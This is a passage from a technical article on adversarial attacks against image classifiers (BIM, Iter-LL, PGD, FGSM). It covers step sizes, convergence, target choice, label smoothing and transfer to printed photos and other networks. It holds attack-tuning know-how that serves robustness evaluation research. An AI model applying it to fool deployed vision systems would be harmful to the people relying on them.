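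The ratio $N\alpha/\epsilon$ is a quick way to check for this. It is 1.25 under the original rule for budgets up to 16, then falls to 1.125 at 32 and about 1.03 at 128. Library defaults often have a higher ratio, but they can fail badly if a user changes only the budget. Foolbox, another library of attacks, avoids the problem in its PGD by defining the step as a fraction of the budget.

| Library and attack | $N\alpha/\epsilon$ at default settings | Total travel if the user changes only the budget, to 32 |
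|---|---|---|
| CleverHans, BIM | 1.67 | 127.5 |
| Torchattacks, BIM | 2.5 | 20 |
| ARES, BIM | 5 | 20 |
| Foolbox, PGD | 1.33 | 42.7 |

In Torchattacks and ARES, a user who asked for a budget of 32 would get an attack that can use only 20 of it. The output would not show the mistake, and the model would look more robust than it is.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a real case involving classifiers that detect cyberattacks from tables of network data. In an earlier conference paper, the same researchers had found PGD weaker than FGSM, and reviewers objected that an iterative refinement of FGSM should be stronger. The 2026 paper therefore tests a range of step sizes. PGD grew steadily stronger as the step size increased, and overtook FGSM at 0.05. The original step size was 0.01, and ten steps of that size cover only a third of a budget of 0.30.

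The paper attributes the effect to how its tabular data was normalised, but the arithmetic is the same for images, and the Torchattacks and ARES defaults could produce the same result. The paper proposes setting $\alpha = \epsilon/N$, which makes the ratio exactly 1. A value can then reach the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction, so this is a minimum step size, and a fairly low one.

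A random start requires still more travel, because a pixel value may begin on the wrong side of its original value and have to move up to $2\epsilon$ to reach the opposite edge of the budget. With Foolbox's PGD defaults, the total travel is $1.33\epsilon$, so about a third of pixel values start too far from a given edge to reach it, even if every step moves towards it. This may not matter much for an ordinary network, which an attack can fool with changes well below the budget.

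Larger steps are an easy way to extend the reach, but they have a cost. The attack relies on each gradient over a longer distance, and each pixel value has fewer levels to choose from. At the extreme, a step as large as the budget leads to the oscillation in the misprinted version of Iter-LL. Smaller steps avoid this but need more computation. For a fixed ratio $r = N\alpha/\epsilon$, the number of steps is

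$$N = \frac{r\,\epsilon}{\alpha},$$

so doubling the budget at the same step size doubles the cost, and so does halving the step size at the same budget.

### Checking for convergence

An attack has converged when more steps no longer change the result. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting the attack's effectiveness against the number of steps, checking that doubling the steps doesn't raise the success rate, and trying other step sizes.

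For Iter-LL, the plot costs almost nothing beyond one long run. The attack starts from the clean image and uses a fixed step size, so the first 20 steps of an 80-step run are identical to a 20-step run. Each step's forward pass also shows how the model classifies the current image. A tester can therefore:

1. fix the budget and the step size, and run the loop for several times as many steps as planned;
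2. record the model's prediction for every image at every step;
3. plot accuracy against the number of steps, and see where the curve becomes flat;
4. repeat the run with a smaller and a larger step size.

An 80-step run on 1,000 images takes 80,000 forward and 80,000 backward passes, about 8% of the number in the original 20-step run on 50,000 images. If the step size depends on the number of steps, as with $\alpha = \epsilon/N$, each number of steps needs its own run.

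Testers also have to decide when to count an image as broken. The simplest method checks only the image at the current step, but fixed-size steps can carry an image into a wrong class and back out again. If testers count an image as broken once any step has fooled the model, the accuracy curve can't rise with more steps. This method is also closer to the behaviour of a real attacker, who can submit the best image rather than the last.

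By this standard, the original results are more conclusive at a budget of 16 than at a budget of 2. At 16, accuracy had already fallen to 0.7%, so more steps could hardly change the conclusion. At 2, the attack stopped after two or three steps with accuracy at 23.3%, and there is no evidence that accuracy had stopped falling. The 23.3% is better read as an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain after a longer run of Iter-LL.

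A flat curve can also be misleading. In the two-pixel example, the target's probability stopped rising after the second step, and only a smaller step size would have shown that it could go higher.

The loss can level off in the same way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran PGD for 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and took the fact that the loss levelled off before the last step as evidence that 20 steps were enough. The steps total five times the budget, which leaves plenty of room for reversals. Still, a single run that levels off may have settled at a poor local optimum. When measuring robustness, the paper sensibly added three random restarts and kept the worst result for each example.

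A number of steps that is enough for one model may be too few for another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest held in 2017, describes a team that attacked several networks at once. The team found that the number of iterations was the most important setting and that adversarially trained models needed significantly more iterations than normal ones. It either gave each model its own number of steps or left a model out of the calculation while its loss indicated that it needed no more. A tester who picks 20 steps because they defeat an undefended Inception v3 may therefore be using too few to test an adversarially trained model.

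Convergence also applies only to the model under attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) fixed the budget at 16 and varied the number of steps from 1 to 20. The success curves of BIM and two related attacks coincided on Inception v3, which supplied the gradients. The same images fooled Inception v4 less often as the number of steps rose.

### Compute budgets and implementations in recent studies

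Step counts are awkward for comparing attacks, because one attack's step may take more computation than another's. Recent studies count queries instead, with each forward pass and each backward pass counting as one query. Iter-LL at a budget of 16 uses about 40 queries per image.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that ran 102 attacks on nine networks under equal query limits. AttackBench keeps the best perturbation that an attack finds within the limit, whereas many libraries return the one from the last step.

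AttackBench scores attacks by what it calls optimality. For each model, it plots accuracy against the budget under one attack, then draws a second curve from the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image. The score is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A^{*}},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy, $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^{*}$ are the areas under the single attack's curve and the combined curve up to that budget. A score of 1, or 100%, means that no other attack in the pool improved on this one.

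APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say that such gaps often come from differences in the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Anyone who tested a defence with the weaker version would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Equal query limits can't prevent this, so testers also need to run their code on a model with known results. For Iter-LL, they can use the undefended Inception v3, whose accuracy should fall to about 0.7% at a budget of 16.

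Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, examined how much extra computation helps attacks that are already strong. They combined several attacks into sets that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and ran them on 30 models, nearly all trained to resist attack. Even the smallest set uses about 100 times as many queries as the original Iter-LL.

Under the L-infinity norm, tripling the queries hardly changed the results. On 13 models not used to choose the attacks, mean optimality rose from 99.29% to 99.57%. At the standard budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, no model's measured accuracy fell by more than 0.6 points. This helps testers with limited computing power, but it applies to a well-chosen set of attacks, not to a single attack with untested settings.

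When extra queries barely lower a model's measured accuracy, a different attack may still lower it further. Even for the model with the largest fall, tripling the queries lowered accuracy only from 33.7% to 33.1%. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, lowered it to 32.2% with about 3,200 queries, while the longer run had used nearly four times as much computation.

Extra queries can never raise the measured accuracy, because the tester keeps the best perturbation found so far. Scionis and colleagues use this to save work. If a new defence already has lower accuracy under the set with the fewest queries than an older one has under the set with the most, the tester can reject it without running more queries.

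The perturbation budget affects the comparison more than the extra queries do. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L-infinity budget under AutoAttack, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. One model led another by 53.9% to 45.2% in accuracy at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets.

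## What aiming at the least likely class gains and loses

Accuracy under attack counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, but Iter-LL aims at one label. A stricter measure, the target-hit rate, is the share of images that the model assigns to that label. As long as the target isn't the true class, every hit is also an error, so the target-hit rate can't exceed the error rate.

An attack that changes nothing would still have an error rate of 21.7% against Inception v3, because the model mislabels that share of clean ImageNet images. Its target-hit rate would be zero, because the model never predicts the class to which it assigns the lowest probability.

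### How often the attack hits its target

In 2019, DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, reported how often attacks on CIFAR-10 produced their target class when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale (about 25 pixel levels). Step-LL succeeded on 13.4% of images and Iter-LL on 100%. A version of Step-LL that takes a random step before computing its gradient succeeded on 31.5%.

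An attack that made the classifier assign every image a random wrong class would hit the target about 11% of the time, so Step-LL had very little control over which class the classifier assigned. The random first step may help because it uses part of the perturbation budget, leaving a shorter gradient step that is less likely to overshoot.

These figures need some caution. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) found that the platform used incorrect implementations that greatly understated what they were testing, so the one-step figures may be too low.

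The same pattern appears in an independent experiment, though. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) ran sign attacks on 1,000 images from each of several datasets. They looked for the smallest budget that produced the target label, and recorded a failure if no budget did.

| Target-hit rate | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random wrong class | 51% | 100% |
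| CIFAR-10, hardest class | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet, random wrong class | 2% | 99% |
| ImageNet, least likely class | 0% | 98% |

The one-step attack, Step-LL, did not make Inception v3 predict the least likely class at any budget, but it gives the network an error rate of about 70% at a budget of 16. Nearly all of those errors must therefore be labels that the attacker didn't choose.

Low accuracy under the attack doesn't show that it produced the kind of error that motivated it, such as mistaking a dog for an airplane. This matters mainly on ImageNet, since Kurakin and colleagues considered untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

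### The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores

The target also changes the gradient that the attack follows. For a label $y$, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the scores is

$$J = -Z_y + \log \sum_k e^{Z_k}.$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $Z_k$ gives $e^{Z_k} / \sum_j e^{Z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_k$. The first term contributes −1 for class $y$ and nothing for the others, so

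$$\nabla_Z J = p - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ is a list with 1 in position $y$ and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.998, 0.0015 and 0.0005, and the first class is correct. For the true label, the gradient is (−0.002, 0.0015, 0.0005). For the least likely label, it is (0.998, 0.0015, −0.9995). The absolute values add up to 0.004 in the first case and about 2 in the second, which is about 500 times as much. BIM uses the gradient for the true label, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class.

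This looks like a good explanation for why BIM stalls near 26% accuracy on Inception v3 while Iter-LL goes below 1%. But both attacks keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient entry. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient for the true label $t$ is

$$\nabla_X J(X, t) = (1 - p_t)\left(\sum_{k \ne t} q_k \nabla_X Z_k - \nabla_X Z_t\right), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_t}.$$

The weights $q_k$ are the other classes' shares of the remaining probability, and they add up to 1. The gradient shrinks only because of the factor $1 - p_t$. This factor is positive and the same for every pixel, so the sign function removes it, and BIM takes a full step whether the model is 60% or 99.99% confident.

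The remaining difference between BIM and Iter-LL is the direction of their steps. BIM moves away from the true class and towards a weighted mix of the other classes, in which the runner-up usually has the largest weight. For a confident model, Iter-LL's first step follows the sign of $\nabla_X Z_{LL} - \nabla_X Z_t$ almost exactly, so it raises the target's score relative to the true class's, and the other classes have almost no effect on it.

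### Why BIM stalls on Inception v3

A tiny gradient can still stop a sign attack if the computer rounds it to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that this happened with defensive distillation, a training method that made their network's scores roughly 100 times larger. As a result, the gradient and the probabilities of the classes it didn't predict were often too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

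Inception v3 is unlikely to have this problem. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to zero only when its class trails the leader by roughly 90 to 100 points of score. Kurakin and colleagues write in their second paper that Inception v3 uses label smoothing by default, which keeps the gaps much smaller. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to a slightly smaller number and shares the difference equally among all the classes. With a smoothing factor $s$ and $K$ classes, the targets are

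$$t_{true} = 1 - s + \frac{s}{K}, \qquad t_{other} = \frac{s}{K}.$$

For 1,000 classes and a common label-smoothing factor of 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A model that matched them would have a logit gap of only about 9 between the correct class and each of the others.

At a budget of 16, BIM leaves the model with 25.9% top-1 accuracy and 28.8% top-5 accuracy, so for 96% of the images the model gets wrong, the true label is no longer even in the top five. For Step-LL, the figure is 61%. BIM seems either to push an image a long way from its true class or to fail completely.

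Kurakin and colleagues found the same split on four networks, using 1,000 images. The table compares the error rates of BIM and FGSM at a budget of 16.

| Network | BIM, top-1 / top-5 error | FGSM, top-1 / top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, first copy | 78% / 76% | 65% / 46% |
| Inception v3, second copy | 79% / 76% | 66% / 46% |
| Inception v3 with a different activation function | 74% / 74% | 70% / 55% |
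| Inception v4 | 73% / 70% | 62% / 40% |

Label smoothing could produce this split if the attack also used the smoothed loss, though this is an inference that no direct experiment supports. With smoothed targets $t$, the gradient with respect to the scores becomes $p - t$ instead of $p - e_y$. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the true class's entry in this gradient is 0.6 − 0.9001, or about −0.3, and BIM lowers that class's score as intended. If the probability is 0.95, the entry is about +0.05. Because BIM moves to increase the loss, it now tends to raise the correct class's score, and the sign function turns even this small entry into a full step.

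Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, derive the same effect from the margin $M_k = Z_{true} - Z_k$, the true class's lead over class $k$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial M_k} = \frac{s}{K} - p_k.$$

Once a wrong class's probability falls below $s/K$, widening the right class's margin over it increases the smoothed loss. An attack that maximises this loss can therefore make a confident model more confident in the right answer.

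Iter-LL would avoid this problem because it lowers the loss for a class whose probability starts close to zero and whose smoothed target is about 0.9. The gradient keeps raising that probability until it exceeds 0.9, and by then the attack has succeeded.

The two papers by Kurakin and colleagues give mixed evidence on which loss the attack used. The second defines $J$ as the cost function used to train the model, which, taken literally, would include label smoothing. The first defines it as the ordinary negative log-probability, and BIM stops improving in that paper too. One could test the idea with little compute by running BIM on the same network with each loss and checking whether the images that survive are mostly those with a clean confidence above 0.9.

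Other untargeted attacks on the same architecture do not stall, so the cause is more likely a quirk in the original setup than a general weakness of BIM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) report in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that BIM fooled Inception v3 on 100% of images and Inception v4 on 99.9%. They define the loss as ordinary cross-entropy. They warn that BIM can get stuck in poor local maxima, but that evidently didn't stop it from fooling the network that supplied the gradients. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, an untargeted iterative sign attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet images, with an average change of about one pixel level.

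Label smoothing can also make an attack fail when the attacker uses the ordinary loss. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a smoothing factor of 0.9 and tested it at a budget of 8/255. It kept 74.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 0.15% under an attack with 20 more-varied starting points. The PGD results already contained a warning sign, because measured accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.8% when the attack went from 10 steps to 20 steps of half the size.

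This second effect probably can't explain the BIM stall. Fu and colleagues saw a marked defence against PGD only with smoothing factors above 0.3, well above the usual 0.1. Their network also had ten classes, so the threshold may differ on ImageNet.

### How far away the target is

A linear model makes it possible to calculate how large a budget each target needs. Let the score of class $k$ be $Z_k = w_k \cdot X + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a list of weights, one for each pixel value. The true class $t$ leads class $k$ by $Z_t - Z_k$. A perturbation $\eta$ reduces that lead by

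$$(w_k - w_t) \cdot \eta.$$

As with FGSM, the attacker gets the largest reduction by matching every sign, which gives $\epsilon \|w_k - w_t\|_1$, where the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The two classes therefore tie at

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{Z_t - Z_k}{\|w_t - w_k\|_1}.$$

The pixel limits at 0 and 255 can only increase this budget. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) gives a condition of the same form for a network that is approximately linear near the image, but it uses 1 in place of the score gap, so it is correct only when the gap is 1.

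The least likely class has the lowest score, so its score gap from the true class, the numerator, is always the largest. This usually makes it the farthest target, but distance also depends on the denominator. An unrelated class whose weights differ greatly from those of the true class has a large denominator, so each unit of budget closes more of the gap.

Both effects appear in the two-pixel example, where the scores are linear. A's score leads B's by 1 and the L1 norm of the weight difference is 2, so B ties with A at a budget of 0.5. A's score leads C's by 2 and the norm is 3, so C ties with A at about 0.67. C's score gap is twice B's, but closing it takes only a third more budget.

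At a budget of 0.55, the attacker can make the model predict B but not C. One step towards C moves both pixels by 0.55 and gives scores of 0.90 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.55 for C. The model predicts B, so the attack causes an error but misses its target.

Even with a budget of 0.67, the attacker cannot make C the top class. C's score can match A's, but B's score is then higher than both. Putting C ahead of A and B takes a budget above 0.75, with the first pixel shifted by about 0.5. Step-LL needs a budget above 1 because it always shifts the first pixel by the whole budget, which helps B.

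Iter-LL can also undo an error it has caused. Suppose it takes six steps of 0.11 with a budget of 0.55, for a total travel of 1.2 times the budget. After five steps, both shifts are 0.55 and the model predicts B. Since B is now the strongest rival to the target, the sixth step moves the first pixel back to 0.44 to lower B's score. The scores become 1.01 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.55 for C, and the model is correct again. BIM would not reverse here, so the model would still give the wrong answer. Counting the attack as successful once any step has fooled the model would avoid this failure.

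On real networks, the distance to each target depends on both the model and the attack. Carlini and Wagner's iterative sign attack needed the average budgets below, converted here to the 0 to 255 scale. They averaged only over successful attacks.

| Dataset | Classes | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 36 | 48 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
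| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.0 (untargeted) | 2.6 | 7.7 (least likely) |

The hardest target needed about 1.9 times the budget of the easiest on MNIST, 2.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 times on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratio is rough, partly because the attack moved in steps of 1/256 and the recorded average could hardly fall below one step. It is also somewhat unclear how the hardest ImageNet target was chosen, because Carlini and Wagner write that they approximated it by sampling 100 classes but label it "least likely" in their results table.

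More classes should widen this range at both ends. With 999 other classes instead of nine, one is more likely to lie very close to the image, and the lowest score is likely to be further below the rest. But the three datasets also differ in their images and networks, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

The size of the change needed to reach the least likely class depends partly on the attack. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack reached that class on ImageNet with an average change of about 2.6 levels, a third of what the sign attack needed. A failure of Iter-LL at a budget of 4 therefore doesn't show that no change within that budget would reach the target.

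DEEPSEC's 100% hit rate is not very surprising given the CIFAR-10 figures. Its budget of about 25 levels was more than four times the average needed for the hardest class on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network, though the networks differed.

### When a distant target makes a defence look better

The choice of target matters more once a defence has moved the wrong classes farther away. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, compared Iter-LL on MNIST with BIM, which they call iterative FGSM. They used 20-layer networks and a budget of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, and trained the defended networks on Step-LL images.

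Two of the defended networks also had an extra term in their training loss that penalised differences between the network's internal representations of a clean image and its altered version. The "bidirectional" form moves both representations closer together, while the "pivot" form moves only the altered image's.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under Iter-LL | Under BIM | Under Carlini and Wagner's attack |
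|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 of 100 |
| Step-LL | 99.6% | 89.0% | 60.2% | 46 of 100 |
| Step-LL, bidirectional term | 99.5% | 97.2% | 88.5% | 81 of 100 |
| Step-LL, pivot term | 99.5% | 96.9% | 88.9% | 82 of 100 |

On the undefended network, the two iterative attacks look equally strong. On the network trained with Step-LL alone, BIM produces a 39.8% error rate and Iter-LL produces 11.0%, which reverses the result on the undefended Inception v3. A tester who used only Iter-LL would report 89% accuracy for a network that BIM reduces to about 60%.

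Na and colleagues used the same step size and rule for the number of steps in both attacks, so the difference must come from the objective. With steps of one pixel level and a budget of 76.5, the rule allows only about 80 steps. In either attack, a pixel could not change direction many times and still reach the limit, and longer runs might have lowered both accuracy figures.

The distance to each class is a plausible explanation. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended MNIST network, the average perturbation needed was 0.14 for the easiest target and 0.26 for the hardest, both within a budget of 0.3. If adversarial training increases all these distances, the farthest class will usually be the first to move outside the budget. BIM can still use a nearer class, but Iter-LL keeps aiming at the farthest.

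Training on Step-LL may also have made the networks resistant specifically to changes towards the least likely class. These results can't separate that explanation from the first. Training another network on FGSM images and running the same two attacks would help separate them, since that network would not have been trained against the least-likely target.

Carlini and Wagner's attack found errors that BIM missed, although Na and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. For the network trained on Step-LL alone, the 46% survival rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but it is still far below the 89% measured with Iter-LL.

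### Other choices of target

On ImageNet, a random target gives most of the benefit of the least likely one. For a photograph of a terrier, only 25 of the 999 wrong classes are other terriers, so a random target is another terrier only 2.5% of the time. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, attacks on a random target needed about a third of the budget that attacks on the least likely class did. However, some random targets are harder to reach than others, so a fair comparison of two models needs either the same targets or many draws.

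In one-step adversarial training on ImageNet, targeting the least likely class works about as well as targeting a random one. Kurakin and colleagues trained one network with Step-LL and another with random targets, then tested both with FGSM. The networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at every perturbation budget from 2 to 16, and the differences were not statistically significant.

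If the model classifies the clean image correctly, the second most likely class is the wrong class with the smallest score gap, so it is a good candidate for the nearest target. It may not be the nearest, because the distance also depends on the weight differences. Aiming at it suits a test that counts any wrong label as an error, but on ImageNet it brings back the confusions between similar breeds.

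The most thorough option is to attack every wrong class and keep the smallest successful change. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for this search. With 20 steps per target, the full search requires 180 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10 and 19,980 on ImageNet.

Fu and colleagues tested a method of this kind on CIFAR-10. It restarts 18 times and chooses a new target class each time. They ran it on their label-smoothed network and on two adversarially trained networks, one of them trained with a method called TRADES.

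| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD with a margin loss | Several targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.2% | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| TRADES | 55.1% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| Label smoothing | 74.8% | 74.1% | 25.0% |

The margin loss measures the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Using it instead of cross-entropy made little difference on the label-smoothed network, but trying several targets reduced the measured accuracy by nearly 50 points. Fixing the target may help because the highest-scoring other class can change during an attack, as it does in the two-pixel example. The extra restarts probably also explain some of the reduction, since both forms of PGD had only one start.

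On the two adversarially trained networks, trying several targets lowered accuracy by only 0.9 and 2.5 points more than ordinary PGD did. The extra computation made little difference where PGD was already working fairly well, but it exposed a large failure on the label-smoothed network. For ImageNet, a tester can avoid most of the computation by trying only the most probable wrong classes, but may miss a less probable class that is easier to reach.

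## Whether the altered images survive cameras, compression and other models

Most of the tests so far fed the attack's exact output to the network that had supplied the gradients. An attacker has much less control when the picture is printed or a website recompresses it, or when the target network's weights are secret. Kurakin and colleagues tested both situations in 2016. Iter-LL was their strongest attack on the original files, but it did worst in both.

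### The destruction rate

To measure how many adversarial images a transformation repairs, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. It covers only images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack:

$$d = \frac{\text{images right when clean, wrong when attacked, right again after the transformation}}{\text{images right when clean, wrong when attacked}}$$

A rate of 0% means that every successful adversarial image survived, and 100% means that none did. Any wrong label counts as survival, so an Iter-LL image still survives if photographing it changes its label from the target class to another wrong class.

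### Printing and photographing the images

For each combination of attack and budget, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked versions of 102 images on an office printer. They photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, and software used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out each picture. The researchers deliberately avoided tight control of the lighting, angle and distance, since small variations might break a perturbation that depended on exact pixel values.

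In what they call the average case, they chose the images at random. The table gives top-1 accuracy at a budget of 16.

| Attack | Attacked files | Photos of attacked images | Photos of clean images | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iter-LL | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Photography lowers accuracy even without an attack, so the 60.0% for Iter-LL should be compared with the 71.1% for photographed prints of unaltered images. Iter-LL lowers accuracy by about 11 points on printed images, compared with 78 points on the digital files. FGSM is the weakest attack on the digital files but the strongest on printed images, where it lowers accuracy by 43 points.

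At a budget of 4, Iter-LL had almost no effect once the images were photographed. The model correctly labelled 75.8% of the photos of attacked images and 76.8% of the photos of clean ones. On the digital files, the attack had cut its accuracy to 9.8%.

At a budget of 16, each destruction rate rests on only roughly 50 to 80 images and could be off by ten percentage points or slightly more. The gaps between the attacks are about 30 points, so their order is probably right. The survival rates are also a lower bound, because Kurakin and colleagues did not try to make the images survive. An attacker who modelled the printer and camera while computing the perturbation should do better.

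### Why confident images survived less well

A real attacker could check each image on a computer and print only the most promising ones. Kurakin and colleagues imitated this with a prefiltered case. They kept only images that the model labelled correctly when clean and for which, after the attack, it assigned a probability of at least 0.8 to a wrong label. The true label also had to be outside the model's top five predictions for the altered image.

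| Destruction rate, average → prefiltered | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% → 49.5% | 46.7% → 32.4% | 33.3% → 14.6% | 12.5% → 5.1% |
| BIM | 71.7% → 80.8% | 52.4% → 77.5% | 52.1% → 64.7% | 40.4% → 60.0% |
| Iter-LL | 82.1% → 93.1% | 90.3% → 91.9% | 86.3% → 88.9% | 72.2% → 87.5% |

At every budget, filtering helped FGSM and hurt both iterative attacks. Some of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but all twelve comparisons fit this pattern, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

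Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" that photography destroys. Each step computes its gradient at the exact pixel values the previous step produced, so later steps can tune the pixels to work together. The images classified with the highest confidence may be the ones tuned the most. FGSM takes only one crude step, so if it produces high confidence, the image has probably moved well past the boundary between two classes, which leaves some margin for the changes that photography introduces.

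The threshold of 0.8 is also easier to meet than it seems. When only one other class is a close competitor, a class reaches a probability of 0.8 with a score about 1.4 higher, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) argues more generally that softmax confidence is a poor guide to the strength of an adversarial example.

### Blur, noise, compression and brightness

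Printing and photographing an image combines several simpler changes. Kurakin and colleagues tested five of these separately on 1,000 images, again at a budget of 16.

No transformation destroyed every adversarial image. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM images and less than 20% of the Iter-LL images. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, as many as 80% to 90% of the images made by the iterative attacks. Iter-LL images were again the most fragile and FGSM images the least.

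If the perturbation depends on fine detail, that would explain why blur and JPEG compression disrupt it more than brightness and contrast changes do. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel value, which leaves the perturbation unchanged except where values reach 255. A contrast change scales the pixel values of the image and the perturbation by the same factor. Blur replaces each value with an average of its neighbours, so neighbouring shifts of +16 and −16 cancel, while two neighbouring shifts of +16 are unchanged. JPEG compression also discards mostly fine detail. The perturbations from iterative attacks look finer than those from FGSM, so blur and compression can remove more of them.

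### Transfer to another network

In their second paper, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among the four undefended networks on which BIM had stalled: Inception v4 and three versions of Inception v3, two of which had different random starting weights. They made 1,000 adversarial images on one network, kept those that changed a correct label to a wrong one, and counted how many were also misclassified by another network.

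| At $\epsilon = 16$ | Transfer rate | Error rate on the other Inception v3 networks, all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% | 52–55% |
| BIM | 30–46% | 46–51% |
| Iter-LL | 9–15% | 30–35% |

Even the low transfer rates for Iter-LL overstate how well the attack transfers, because they include some images that the second network would have mislabelled anyway. The Inception v3 networks mislabel about 22% of clean images, so the transferred Iter-LL images add only 8 to 13 percentage points of error.

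A larger budget helps the altered images fool a second network. When the budget rose from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the second network grew by more than 20%. A tester who looks only at the source network would therefore see little benefit in going beyond 8.

### Overfitting to one model

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network that supplies the gradients. Dong and colleagues developed this into an analogy with training, in which the attacker "trains" an image on one network and transfer is how well the image performs on other networks.

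Their experiments support the analogy. As they increased BIM from one step to ten on Inception v3, its success on other networks gradually fell. Making the images on more networks, the equivalent of more training data, raised its success. BIM images made on any one of three other networks fooled Inception v3 27% to 38% of the time, but images made on all three fooled it 72.1% of the time.

They also added momentum, which makes each step follow a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one:

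$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_X J(X_t, y)}{\|\nabla_X J(X_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad X_{t+1} = X_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of the past total to keep. Images made with momentum on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for BIM and 28.2% for FGSM, and still fooled Inception v3 every time. Dong and colleagues think the steadier direction keeps the image out of small regions of error specific to one network. They also mention that momentum may simply make the whole perturbation larger. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget and BIM often doesn't, so size may also explain part of FGSM's advantage over BIM.

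*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) connects poor transfer between models with the fragility of adversarial images that Kurakin and colleagues saw under image transformations. Its attack applies a random transformation, such as resizing and padding, before computing each gradient. The perturbation must therefore work on many versions of the picture, much as data augmentation stops a network from memorising its training images.

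Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the gap between Iter-LL and BIM, because both take the same number of steps of the same size. The gap may instead come from their gradients. In Iter-LL, the weight on lowering the true class's score equals that class's current probability, which is close to zero once the attack has succeeded. The remaining steps mostly increase the network's confidence in the target class. BIM keeps lowering the true class's score until the last step, which probably helps more on a second network, where any wrong label counts as a success. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

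### Later work on targeted transfer

Making a second network assign the chosen label is much harder than making it misclassify the image. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that earlier researchers had exaggerated the difficulty by stopping after 20 steps or fewer. They combined momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients, and ran the attack for 300 steps at a budget of 16. They also replaced cross-entropy with a logit loss, which raises the target label's score. In a test using two common image classifiers, DenseNet-121 assigned the target label to 26.9% of the images made on ResNet-50 with 20 steps of cross-entropy, and to 72.5% of those made with 300 steps of the logit loss.

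One experiment varied the target class's rank in the model's predictions for the clean image, down to the least likely of the 1,000 classes.

| Target-hit rate on another network | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit loss | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |

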